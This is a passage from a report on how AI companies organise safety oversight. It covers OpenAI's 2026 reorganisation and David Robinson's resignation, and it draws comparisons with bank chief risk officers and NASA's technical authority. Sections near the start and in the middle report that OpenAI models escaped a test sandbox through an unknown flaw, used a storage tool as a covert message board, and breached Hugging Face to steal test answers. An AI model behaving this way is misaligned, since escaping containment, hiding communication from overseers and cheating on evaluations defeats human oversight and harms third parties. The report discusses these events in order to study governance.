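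For release decisions, it matters most that somebody puts the specialists' findings together. Much of the disagreement is instead over whether specialists without a head of their own are still a team, which matters less. In July, for example, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a locked-down test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test, Fortune (2026) reported. A cybersecurity specialist would notice the skill of the break-in, and an alignment specialist would notice that the models had cheated. Someone has to be responsible for seeing that the danger comes from the combination.

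According to OpenAI, that person is Jain. She also runs safety systems, so she has less time for preparedness than a full-time head would. But she may have more power to act, because she manages both the people who assess the risks and the people who build the guardrails. Under the earlier arrangement, a head of preparedness who wanted a new safeguard might have had to ask another department to build it.

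Her position is also some distance from the top. A cybersecurity lead's warnings would go through Jain, Glaese and presumably Chen before reaching Altman. If each passed on 70 per cent of warnings, as in the earlier illustration, only about 34 per cent would reach him by that route. The Safety Advisory Group offers a second route, but Agarwal, who led it in 2025, left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

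### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and had led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His published criticism concerns how the company works. He does not blame the July reorganisation or ask for safety staff to report to somebody else, so his resignation does not show that he objected to the merger.

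Robinson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), criticizes OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which it releases models, looks for problems and then improves the guardrails. He thinks this guarantees occasional failures, and that these become more serious as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to plan slowly and build in several layers of protection, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

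Robinson also criticised OpenAI's hiring. He wrote that he had "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running nuclear reactors or keeping the financial system stable. He described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He had considered staying to push for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about large changes.

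OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also listed stronger security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that would detect worrying behaviour earlier in training. These measures are specific, and OpenAI had recently paused work to its own disadvantage. But Pusateri's reply does not address Robinson's point about hiring, and it only partly addresses his point about pace, because someone at OpenAI still has to notice the need to slow down.

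Robinson wants layers of protection, which work best when they do not all fail for the same reason. Two reviewers with the same manager and the same deadline may well make the same mistake, which is a reason to have at least one of them report separately. His criticism of culture, however, suggests that separate reporting may not be enough. If everyone at a company believes that it can fix faults after launch, a head of safety who reports to the board may believe it too. Robinson looked for much of the remedy in "stronger incentives for safety" that the company does not control.

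### Does embedding help staff find and fix problems early?

Chen and Brockman's argument is strongest on access to information. Earlier interviews at other companies found that reviewers often heard about products late and that product teams sometimes restricted what they could test. Staff who work beside the researchers avoid both problems. At Alder, an embedded reviewer would have heard in February that Steward would pay bills without asking the customer. She could have suggested a confirmation step while it was still a small design change, three months before the advertising depended on unattended payment.

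Embedded staff can also fix the problems they find. A separate reviewer usually reports faults and waits for others to fix them, while an embedded researcher may be able to change the training data herself the same day. Many problems fixed this way are never raised as objections. A company with good embedded staff might therefore have fewer recorded disputes, and fewer that its governance lead won, than a company with worse products.

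The Hugging Face breach is a harder test, because OpenAI had warning signs but did not act on them in time. Spotting a problem early helps only if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI's agents had turned Artifactory, a tool for storing software, into an improvised message board, and they later exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

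Those signals appeared weeks before the breach, so at least some of them probably came before the merger. The merger therefore cannot explain why OpenAI missed them. Chen might say that the episode supports the change, because safety staff closer to the experiments would have understood the message board sooner. That is plausible, but the people running the experiments were presumably closest. If they saw the signals and carried on, their attention or incentives were more likely the problem than distance from the experiments.

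OpenAI's later restraint is equally hard to credit to the merger. The company halted some work on Astra four weeks after putting safety under Glaese, but the breach happened in between and gave every executive a reason for caution, whatever the reporting line.

The reorganisation may also have made things worse for a while. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as the models were escaping from their test environments. Staff who have recently changed managers may not know who should receive a warning. A company that reorganises every year risks this confusion each time, and may never keep one structure long enough to find out how well it works.

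### Does a separate line free staff to object?

The case for separate reporting is based on pay, goals and promotion. When a safety reviewer reports to a research leader, delaying a model may delay the main achievement that leader will be judged on, and he also writes her appraisal. A separate manager who is judged on the quality of reviews has much less reason to punish her for a delay.

Reporting lines also determine who hears about a disagreement. Suppose a safety lead at OpenAI wants two more weeks of testing and a research lead wants to launch. If both report to Glaese, she can settle the matter herself, and Altman and the board may never learn of it. If their lines meet only at Altman, the chief executive, one of them must give way or the dispute must go to him. Separate lines therefore bring more disagreements to the chief executive. This takes more of his time, and he may understand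 the tests less well than someone who has worked on alignment.

How well the merged arrangement works depends heavily on who holds the combined job. Glaese came from alignment, so she may listen to safety staff more sympathetically than a separate executive who knows little about models. Her successor could be a researcher without that background, who might respond quite differently to a tester's objection even with the same title and reporting line.

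Independence matters more when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to require a pause in development. According to Fortune's report on the breach, outside experts thought the models might have reached the level at which OpenAI's own policy required one. A person responsible for both research and safety would have to stop their own expensive work if they agreed, which gives them a strong reason to look for a harmless explanation of ambiguous evidence. OpenAI did conclude two weeks later that it could not rule out that level for Astra, so a person in that position can evidently reach such a conclusion, though it is easier when the public and lawmakers are already alarmed.

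Separating safety staff from research can also fail. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, although both had their own leaders and identities. Senior executives controlled the teams' budgets, however separate the teams were from research. A separate team can also lose touch with the work. If Alder's reviewers sat on another floor and saw Steward only in May, they might object freely to things they only half understood, and engineers would have some justification for ignoring them.

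### Mixed designs

Most of these difficulties arise when one group has to do all the safety work. A company can instead put some safety staff among the developers and have a separate reviewer judge the result. NASA's separate software checkers are one model for this reviewer. A second reporting line to the board, as Schuett proposes for chief risk officers, would let the reviewer raise concerns without going through management.

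The benefit is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 serious faults arise in Alder's products over several years:

- **Embedded reviewers only:** They notice 80 faults, because they see the work early, but press only half of them against their own managers. Forty faults reach someone who can act.
- **Separate reviewers only:** They notice 50, because they arrive late, but press 90 per cent of those. Forty-five reach someone who can act.
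- **Both, with shared results:** The embedded staff notice 80 and must send every test result to the separate reviewers, who press 90 per cent. Seventy-two reach someone who can act.

The first two results are close enough that a small change reverses them. If embedded reviewers pressed 60 per cent of the faults they noticed, 48 would get through, which is better than the separate team. Which structure works better depends on how much a company's managers discourage objections and how late its reviewers arrive, which may be why experienced people disagree about the two.

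The third result depends on embedded staff sharing all their test results. If they know that every recorded result goes to the separate reviewers, they may start discussing the worst ones in person instead of recording them. If they recorded 50 instead of 80, the separate reviewers would press 45, and the mixed design would do no better than separate reviewers alone. Alder could reduce this risk by having its testing software send the results automatically and by letting the separate reviewers run a few tests of their own.

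The other choice in such a design is who controls the reviewers' pay. Alder could place two reviewers with the Steward engineers from January but let the AI governance lead set their goals and write their appraisals. The reviewers would hear about unattended payment in February, and the head of engineering could not use pay or appraisals to punish them for objecting to it. He could still exclude them from meetings, and after a year beside the engineers they might come to share the engineers' hopes for the launch. Moving reviewers to a different product every year or so would help with this, but they would lose some of the detailed knowledge that justified embedding them.

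OpenAI already has most of the parts of a mixed design. Its specialists work under the vice-president of research and safety, and the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee provide further checks. The advisory group's independence depends partly on its members' ordinary jobs. If most of them otherwise work for Glaese, the group adds little independent judgment. The outside evaluators mentioned in Pusateri's reply are further removed from Glaese, although OpenAI still decides which models they see and for how long.

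A mixed design can also leave some risks untested. Embedded staff may assume that the separate reviewer will catch anything serious, while the reviewer assumes that colleagues closer to the model have checked the basics. Product managers in Smith and colleagues' interviews made similar assumptions about other teams. At Alder, the engineers' own reviewers might test whether Steward reads invoices correctly and the governance lead's staff might test whether it protects customers' data, without either group trying a forged invoice. The simplest safeguard is a written list, agreed in January, that gives each test one owner.

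## Did banks with more senior risk officers take less risk?

Seven AI release disputes are far too few to measure the effect of rank. Better statistics exist for a similar job at banks, where the chief risk officer (CRO) judges risks that other executives want to take. Banks differ widely in how much standing they give the CRO.

At the end of 2007, the United States had more than 5,000 bank holding companies, companies that own one or more banks. Those with listed shares must disclose the pay of their five best-paid executives, so researchers can use public data to estimate a risk officer's standing. The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 put all of these banks under stress at roughly the same time. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 led regulators to require a chief risk officer at the largest banks, including a few that had not chosen to have one.

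Several of the studies measure banks' tail risk, which is the size of their losses on their worst days. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) calculates it by averaging the falls in each bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of a year's trading days, about 13 days. Two banks' shares could both rise 10 per cent over a year, while one bank's shares fell by an average of 2 per cent on its 13 worst days and the other's by 8 per cent. The second bank would have four times the tail risk. This measure suits the job of a chief risk officer (CRO), which is to stop bets that earn traders steady bonuses for years and then lose enormous sums. Banks earn money by taking risks, so nobody expects a CRO to prevent every loss.

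### Banks that ranked and paid their risk officers highly

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of American banking assets at the end of 2007. They read the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts about each one for each year.

| Item | What they recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | Whether one officer was responsible for risk across the company | 81% yes |
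| Executive rank | Whether the CRO was an executive officer | 40% yes |
| Top five | Whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives | 21% yes |
| Relative pay | The CRO's pay, without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| Experienced committee | Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance | 31% yes |
| Active committee | Whether that committee met more often than the average one | 44% yes |

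They then combined the six items into one score using principal component analysis. This method puts the items on a common scale and finds the weights, with their overall size fixed, that spread the banks' scores as widely as possible. Items that tend to occur together get the most weight. For example, if banks that pay their CRO well usually also make the CRO an executive officer, both items count heavily. An item unrelated to the others would count for little. Because the weights were calculated this way, the researchers could not choose ones that favoured their theory. They recalculated the weights each year using only that year's data.

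Relative pay is the weakest item in the index. Companies disclosed the CRO's pay only when the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, which happened in about a fifth of cases. For other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below that of the fifth-best-paid executive. If a bank had no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. These assumptions make many junior risk officers look more senior than they were, which probably makes a benefit from seniority harder to detect. The results became stronger when the researchers gave banks without a CRO a zero for this item.

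Banks with a high score in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five in six of its peers, was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same gap was associated with tail risk between 5.4 and 13.2 per cent lower, depending on the method. For an average bank, a 13.2 per cent reduction would be useful but modest, cutting the typical fall on its worst days from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent.

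It is less clear how the stronger risk officers achieved this. High-scoring banks at first appeared to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size. In ordinary years, the score had no relationship with share returns, so shareholders had little reason to demand a strong risk officer.

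Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and colleagues on mortgage lenders, which measured a risk manager's power by their share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders where this share was higher had lower default rates on the mortgages they made. Mortgage defaults are closer to a release decision than tail risk is, because a lender approves or refuses each mortgage. But a lender that already turned away weak borrowers might also have been more willing to pay its risk manager well.

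### Reporting to the board, the chief executive or the finance chief

Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures rank and pay but not reporting lines. The main evidence on reporting lines comes from Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They recorded how 372 American banks organised risk management in 2006 and followed the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They could get data on reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly large ones. The CRO reported to the board at seven of these and to the chief executive at six. The others had a different arrangement or no CRO. Before the crisis, most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

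In the researchers' basic estimate, which allows for size, capital and other characteristics, shares in banks whose CRO reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more during the crisis than shares in other banks. Shares in banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less. Shares in the average bank in the sample fell from $100 to about $74. Applying the estimates to that figure gives about $98 for a bank whose CRO reported to the board and $46 for one whose CRO reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues explain this by a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants growth may give a CRO's warnings too little attention, and the directors may not hear them.

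Effects this large are hard to believe, and they are based on just 13 banks. If one of the six banks had lost 90 per cent of its value instead of 30 per cent, the average for the six would have fallen by ten percentage points. A bank's share returns also depend on luck as well as on how much risk it took.

Rank made no clear difference in this study. Among all 372 banks, those with a CRO on the executive board did not have significantly better returns. The six banks whose CROs reported to the chief executive did worst, even though all six CROs sat on the executive board. These findings are hard to reconcile with Ellul and Yerramilli's results. The samples may explain part of the disagreement, since half of the 372 banks had less than $1.3 billion in assets, and a seat on the executive board may mean little at a bank with only a few executives. Ellul and Yerramilli also combined rank with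 pay and the quality of the board's committee, and a seat alone may achieve less.

Davies reported in *Reporting for duty* in 2008 that many banks were moving their CROs closer to the chief executive. Several had recently made the change, including Citi, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers, and a recruiter called it best practice. Lehman went bankrupt that September, too soon to judge the effect of its change. The risk officers Davies interviewed disagreed about the value of reporting to the chief executive. Carl-Johan Granvik of Nordea said that it got him into all the essential meetings, and that he would struggle to make his case from two or three ranks lower. The CRO of a large global bank, who reported to its finance director, said, "It's largely irrelevant where the CRO reports." He cared more about having a seat on the management board.

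Goldman Sachs's experience supports his view. Its head of risk reported to the chief financial officer, yet the bank had written off only $3 billion on its subprime mortgage investments, considerably less than most of its competitors. UBS, which had a group chief risk officer, had written off $37.5 billion. David Viniar, Goldman's finance chief, attributed Goldman's approach to constant discussion between traders, controllers, risk managers and senior management. He added that the traders who managed risk best ended up among the firm's most senior people.

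Goldman's risk function was still independent in the sense used here, because the finance chief did not run the trading desks. Goldman's example suggests that a CRO can work well under an executive who takes risk seriously and has the chief executive's attention. But it is only one bank, and it may have been lucky. UBS's problem was also partly organisational, because separate units monitored market risk (falling prices) and credit risk (borrowers failing to pay), which made it harder to see related dangers together. A different reporting line for the CRO would not have fixed that.

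### Do cautious banks choose strong risk officers?

Each bank decides how senior its chief risk officer is, so a link between seniority and safety may reflect the kind of bank that makes the choice. In an invented example of 100 banks, half are cautious and half are aggressive. On their worst days, the cautious banks' shares fall by 4 per cent and the aggressive banks' by 6 per cent, whatever their risk officers do. Most of the cautious banks have a senior risk officer, and most of the aggressive ones have a junior one.

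| | Cautious banks (4% falls) | Aggressive banks (6% falls) | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 4.4% |
| Weak risk officer | 10 | 40 | 5.6% |

Strong risk officers have no effect on tail risk, although comparing the two rows would suggest that they reduce it by 21 per cent.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly address this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years. A bank's constant caution can't explain the results of this comparison, because it is the same before and after the bank promotes its CRO. Stronger risk officers were still linked with lower tail risk, and the 13.2 per cent estimate comes from this comparison. This is the best evidence in their study that strong risk officers help reduce risk.

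The comparison does not help if a bank's attitude to risk changes. A new chief executive might sell risky investments and promote the CRO in the same year, and the CRO would then get credit for the sale. To reduce this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli used changes in the scores of similar banks to predict a bank's own score. A bank may promote its CRO to copy its competitors, without wanting to become more cautious, and a fall in its risk would then be easier to attribute to the promotion. But similar banks may also become more cautious at the same time because they react to the same bad news. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole link, though they think a bank's attitude and its CRO's seniority both matter and are very hard to separate.

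They found clearer signs of lasting differences between banks after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses that year had lower risk management scores than other banks from 1999 to 2009. They did not strengthen their risk management more than others did, as would be expected if banks learned from bad experiences. Aebi and colleagues similarly found that banks whose shares fell furthest in 1998 tended to do badly again a decade later, although this pattern was not significant among the large banks. A bank's culture therefore seems to shape both its risks and its risk officer's position for a long time.

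In a simple comparison, selection can also make risk officers look less useful than they are, because banks in dangerous businesses may hire the strongest ones. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at banks with thinner capital, chief executives whose pay rewarded volatile share prices, and larger trading operations in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price.

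### The Dodd–Frank Act as an experiment

A legal requirement reduces selection bias because it also applies to banks that would not have chosen to appoint a CRO. The Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 in response to the crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. The Federal Reserve's rules under the act also required companies with at least $50 billion to have a CRO. The CRO needed experience in assessing a bank's risks and had to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Banks had until January 2015 to appoint one. A 2018 law raised the threshold for risk committees to $50 billion.

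*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the requirements made banks safer, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It measured risk mainly by volatility, or how much a bank's share price moves from day to day, and checked the results using tail risk, the risk of rare, large losses.

Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups. For CROs, the groups were four banks that had no CRO when the act passed and 19 that already had one. All were above the threshold and faced the act's other new rules, so those rules should have affected both groups similarly. A larger fall in risk at the four banks would suggest that their new CROs had helped.

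The result went the other way. These invented figures show a difference of about the size that the researchers estimated:

| | Daily volatility before | Daily volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that had to appoint a CRO | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| Banks that already had one | 3.0% | 1.7% | −1.3 points |

Volatility fell in both groups, but by 0.4 points less at the banks with new CROs, a difference equal to 23 per cent of the typical bank's level. Banks that already had a CRO had seen larger increases in risk during the crisis, so they had further to fall, which is a more likely explanation than that appointing a CRO raised volatility. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant.

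Their second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $10.1 billion in assets is much like one with $9.9 billion, but only the larger one must have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop abruptly at $10 billion. The researchers found no significant drop among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets. They could not run this test for CROs because only three suitable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

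Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither requirement had a causal effect on bank risk. This is reasonably well supported for risk committees, since 14 banks had to create or improve one. The version published in 2024 also found no fall in risk at banks that the law had forced to set up a committee. For CROs, the conclusion depends on only four banks, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found.

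More importantly, the researchers measured only whether a CRO was present. They counted any executive with "risk" in the title and could not tell whether that person reported to the chief executive and the committee, as the rules required. Some of the four banks may already have had somebody doing the work under another title, and for them the mandate may have changed little except the title. When Ellul and Yerramilli also counted officers with other titles, such as a chief credit officer responsible for the whole company, every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008.

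Individual cases are also inconclusive. JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). Banking Dive reports that Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no CRO for much of the year before it collapsed.

### Can a chief risk officer make a bank less careful?

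Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argue that chief risk officers (CROs) encouraged the risks they were supposed to control. They studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a CRO used substantially more of the riskiest derivatives, including swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between two parties, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked. These banks did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If they had simply been growing, they would probably have bought more of both.

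According to figures reported by Newswise, the value of the assets underlying JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when the bank promoted a CRO, and 2008. But the whole market was growing very fast in those years, so one bank's increase is weak evidence of how its CRO affected risk-taking.

The researchers offer two explanations, the first of which concerns the CROs themselves. During the boom of the 1990s, some banks questioned whether they needed powerful risk managers. Risk managers then presented themselves as people who could increase profits, and promised the highest return for a given amount of risk. A risk manager with that aim may see unused room under a risk limit as waste and recommend derivatives to fill it. Mikes describes similar pressure in *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, from corporate governance guidelines that encouraged risk managers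 to act as "business partners".

The second explanation is moral licensing, psychologists' term for a tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as when someone who has been to the gym feels entitled to a large dessert. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin apply the idea to whole organisations. When a bank appoints a CRO, managers on the trading desks may feel that someone else is now handling risk, and check their own trades less carefully. The appointment could make a bank riskier even if the CRO is competent and cautious.

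The evidence for either explanation is indirect, because the researchers observed appointments and derivatives, not what traders thought. Banks may also have hired CROs to prepare for a planned expansion in derivatives, which would fit Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that banks with larger derivatives operations had stronger risk management. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in derivatives trading at banks that had to appoint a CRO. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the derivatives study, also highlighted other powerful groups, so CROs were probably not the only people pushing banks toward derivatives.

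Many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell suggested that Canadian CROs may have had different aims, or that chief executives and large investors controlled them better. If so, the effect of appointing a CRO depends heavily on what the bank asks that person to do.

The CRO title has covered very different jobs. Susan Bies, who became First Tennessee's first CRO in 1995, recalled in American Banker's *How Crisis Transformed the Bank Chief Risk Officer* that she had dealt mostly with operational risk, such as errors and system failures. The officers in charge of lending risk and of balancing assets against liabilities did not report to her. In a study that counts titles, she would be in the same category as a CRO responsible for every risk in the bank.

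### Voluntary and required risk committees

Risk may also be the wrong thing to measure. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) theorize that a board risk committee can be valuable even when it does not reduce risk. Directors of a complex bank depend on estimates that accountants do not produce, such as how much a portfolio could lose in a bad month. A committee can check whether these estimates are reliable. If they are, the directors may reasonably decide to take more risk. A good committee would prevent only excessive risk, meaning risk for which the bank earns too little in return.

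In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers compared large banks that set up a committee before 2010, which they treat as voluntary, with banks that did so later because of the Dodd–Frank Act. They followed each bank before and after the change, using data from 2003 to 2018.

| | Committee set up before 2010 | Committee set up in 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Tail risk | Lower | No significant change |
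| Volatility | Higher | No significant change |
| With more expert members | Fewer bad loans; better return for the risk taken | Higher loan losses; higher profits |

Voluntary committees were associated with fewer bad loans when more of their members were experts. If half the members were experts instead of none, bad loans were lower by about 0.25 per cent of the bank's assets, at a time when the average was around 0.5 per cent. The definition of an expert was generous, since a business degree was enough.

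However, banks that set up a committee voluntarily had lower profits and share returns afterwards, and large banks that had a committee in 2006 were no safer during the financial crisis than those without one. The split between voluntary and legally required committees is also rough, because some banks that set one up after 2010 might have done so without the law.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 14 chairs of bank risk committees in 2017, after the requirements had taken effect. The chairs spoke to their CROs directly, and none described a chief executive trying to prevent it. They stressed that they heard bad news sooner when they had a good relationship with the CRO. They seldom disagreed with management about risk policy, rating the frequency 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The low score could mean that management had already taken the committee's views into account, or that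 the committee did not press very hard. Chairs are also likely to describe their own committees favourably.

These findings fit a simple explanation of why the earlier studies disagreed. A bank that wants a strong CRO gives that person pay, staff and access to the board, and benefits from it, but a bank that appoints a CRO because a regulator insists may provide little more than the title. Ellul and Yerramilli measured several signs of a CRO's strength and found lower risk, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured the title and found no improvement.

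The same pattern would appear if CROs had no effect but cautious banks, which were safer for other reasons, tended to choose strong CROs. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a rule that made some banks give their CROs more power, for instance higher pay or the right to block a trade, while leaving similar banks unaffected. None of these studies had one. Comparing each bank with itself over time suggests a real but modest effect. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, since a bank can change its attitude to risk and its CRO's position at the same time.

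### What carries over to AI releases?

The selection problem applies equally to AI companies. The seniority of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may have contributed to the company's restraint, or the founders' attitude may explain both. A survey that found fewer harmful releases at companies with senior leads would have the same problem.

Moral licensing may also occur in AI companies, because it depends on how people divide responsibility rather than on anything specific to banks. Suppose Alder's engineers catch 60 of every 100 serious faults on their own. Alder then appoints a senior AI governance lead, whose team finds 30 per cent of the faults the engineers miss, which adds 12 and brings the total to 72. If the engineers then relax and catch only 40, the lead's team finds 18 of the remaining 60 and the total falls to 58, leaving Alder slightly less safe than it would have been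 without the appointment. A company can watch for this by continuing to count the faults its engineers find before a review begins.

AI governance leads may also face the temptation that Pernell, Jung and Dobbin describe in CROs. A lead who wins a place on the executive team by promising faster launches may find it hard to ask for a delay.

The size of the banking effects does not carry over to AI companies. A bank's losses usually show up in its share price, so researchers can compare dozens of banks every year with the same measure. If Steward paid forged invoices, the losses might fall on households, and Alder's shares could still rise because the product was selling well. Some harms from a release may also take years to appear. Thirteen banks were too few to give a reliable estimate for reporting lines, and a study of frontier AI developers might have even fewer companies to compare.

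Bank CROs have outside support that most AI governance leads lack. Supervisors inspect large banks regularly, and the committee chairs whom Stulz and colleagues interviewed spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters. An executive who overrules a CRO may have to explain the decision to an examiner. Some of the apparent benefit of a senior CRO may come from this pressure, so promoting an AI governance lead without similar outside scrutiny may achieve less.

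These researchers also did not observe who won arguments. A CRO might lose every dispute at a bank that stayed safe because its traders proposed few dangerous deals, or win most disputes at a bank that still lost heavily because its traders kept proposing reckless ones. The banking studies are therefore evidence about whether a company with a senior risk officer ends up safer, which is related to but different from whether that officer prevails. Evidence about lawyers, data protection officers and engineers comes closer to showing what happens to individual objections, but it lacks the banking studies' large samples.

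## What must accompany rank for an objection to hold?

Engineers, company lawyers, data protection officers and drug quality staff sometimes have to oppose their employers' plans. Employers and lawmakers have given them support besides rank, including a separate budget, different pay, protection from dismissal and a right to refuse. Their record gives some idea of how much rank helps an objector who lacks such support.

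### NASA separates technical decisions from the schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam.

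After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, which budget cuts had left short of resources, staff, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that NASA had not fixed these problems, though the board had expected it to. The shuttle programme's managers were still responsible for cost, schedule and safety at once, and much of the safety work depended on the programme's money.

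The board recommended a Technical Engineering Authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Spaceflight Now published the authority's proposed powers, several of which would transfer easily to Alder.

| Power proposed for NASA's authority | Equivalent at Alder |
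|---|---|
| Be the only body that can waive a technical standard | Only the AI governance lead could let Steward launch after a failed test |
| Decide what counts as an anomaly | The lead would decide whether nine forged payments are a fault or an acceptable error rate |
| Own the system for reporting hazards | The head of engineering could not close a fault report without her staff |
| Verify launch readiness independently | Her staff would run the repeat test themselves |

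The power to grant waivers is easy to overlook. A waiver is permission to fly even though something does not meet the standard. If the managers who want to launch can also grant waivers, they can get around even a strict standard with little more than paperwork.

NASA responded by setting up an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office. According to a status report on SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the changes concluded that they met the board's intent, because the authority would consider waivers free of the programme's budget and schedule pressures. NASA had also created an Engineering and Safety Center to make independent technical assessments. But the task group was judging a new arrangement, so it could not know how it would work years later with a launch date approaching.

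An objection may be more likely to hold if the developer has to prove the product safe, as the test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule suggests. Five of the capsule's thrusters failed as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. NASA had seen thruster failures on both earlier uncrewed flights, and accepted the risk without resolving the underlying heat problem. Investigators later interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), one compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill", and some had felt that NASA was expected to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

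Yet the more cautious side prevailed on the most urgent question, and NASA flew Starliner back empty instead of bringing the astronauts home in it. Another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one working thruster to control movement in one direction. If that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. It is unclear from published accounts of the investigation whether the decision depended on NASA's technical authorities, but dissent evidently could succeed there, even in meetings where participants remembered yelling.

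The investigation also identified pressures that a separate budget for reviewers would not remove. NASA accepted more risk with Boeing because it wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch. A team that always seems about to launch never quite reaches the early stage at which large changes are easy to make.

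NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed senior leaders for not stepping in and said that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). NASA had also not classified the Starliner flight as a mishap while the astronauts were still in space. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that classifying it as one then would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about their return. This supports the Columbia investigators' view that the right to name a problem is itself a power.

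In May 2026 NASA raised the rank of its chief engineer by giving the job to the associate administrator, one of the agency's most senior officials (Isaacman, 2026, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*). The heads of NASA's missions would report directly to the administrator. Isaacman argued that an associate administrator who no longer ran the missions could judge them more objectively, in keeping with the Columbia investigation's conclusions.

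The argument is reasonable, but the new chief engineer is only partly separate from the missions. He still manages the directors of the NASA centres, which supply the missions with people and facilities, and he has less time for engineering than someone with no other job. Isaacman also asked him to strengthen the technical authorities with a bias towards achieving NASA's goals, "with rigorous impatience", although a review of their position had to preserve their independence. NASA's less conspicuous plan to fund critical skills at its centres, whether or not a current mission needs them, may help engineers more, because an engineer who delays a mission may then depend less on it for her job.

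Staffing is also a limit, since a reviewer may have every formal protection but lack the colleagues to run the tests. NASA's safety panel listed adequate resources among its principles for technical authority, along with independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards and committed leaders. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel worried that departures and budget uncertainty would weaken the agency's oversight.

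### Boeing moves 50,000 engineers

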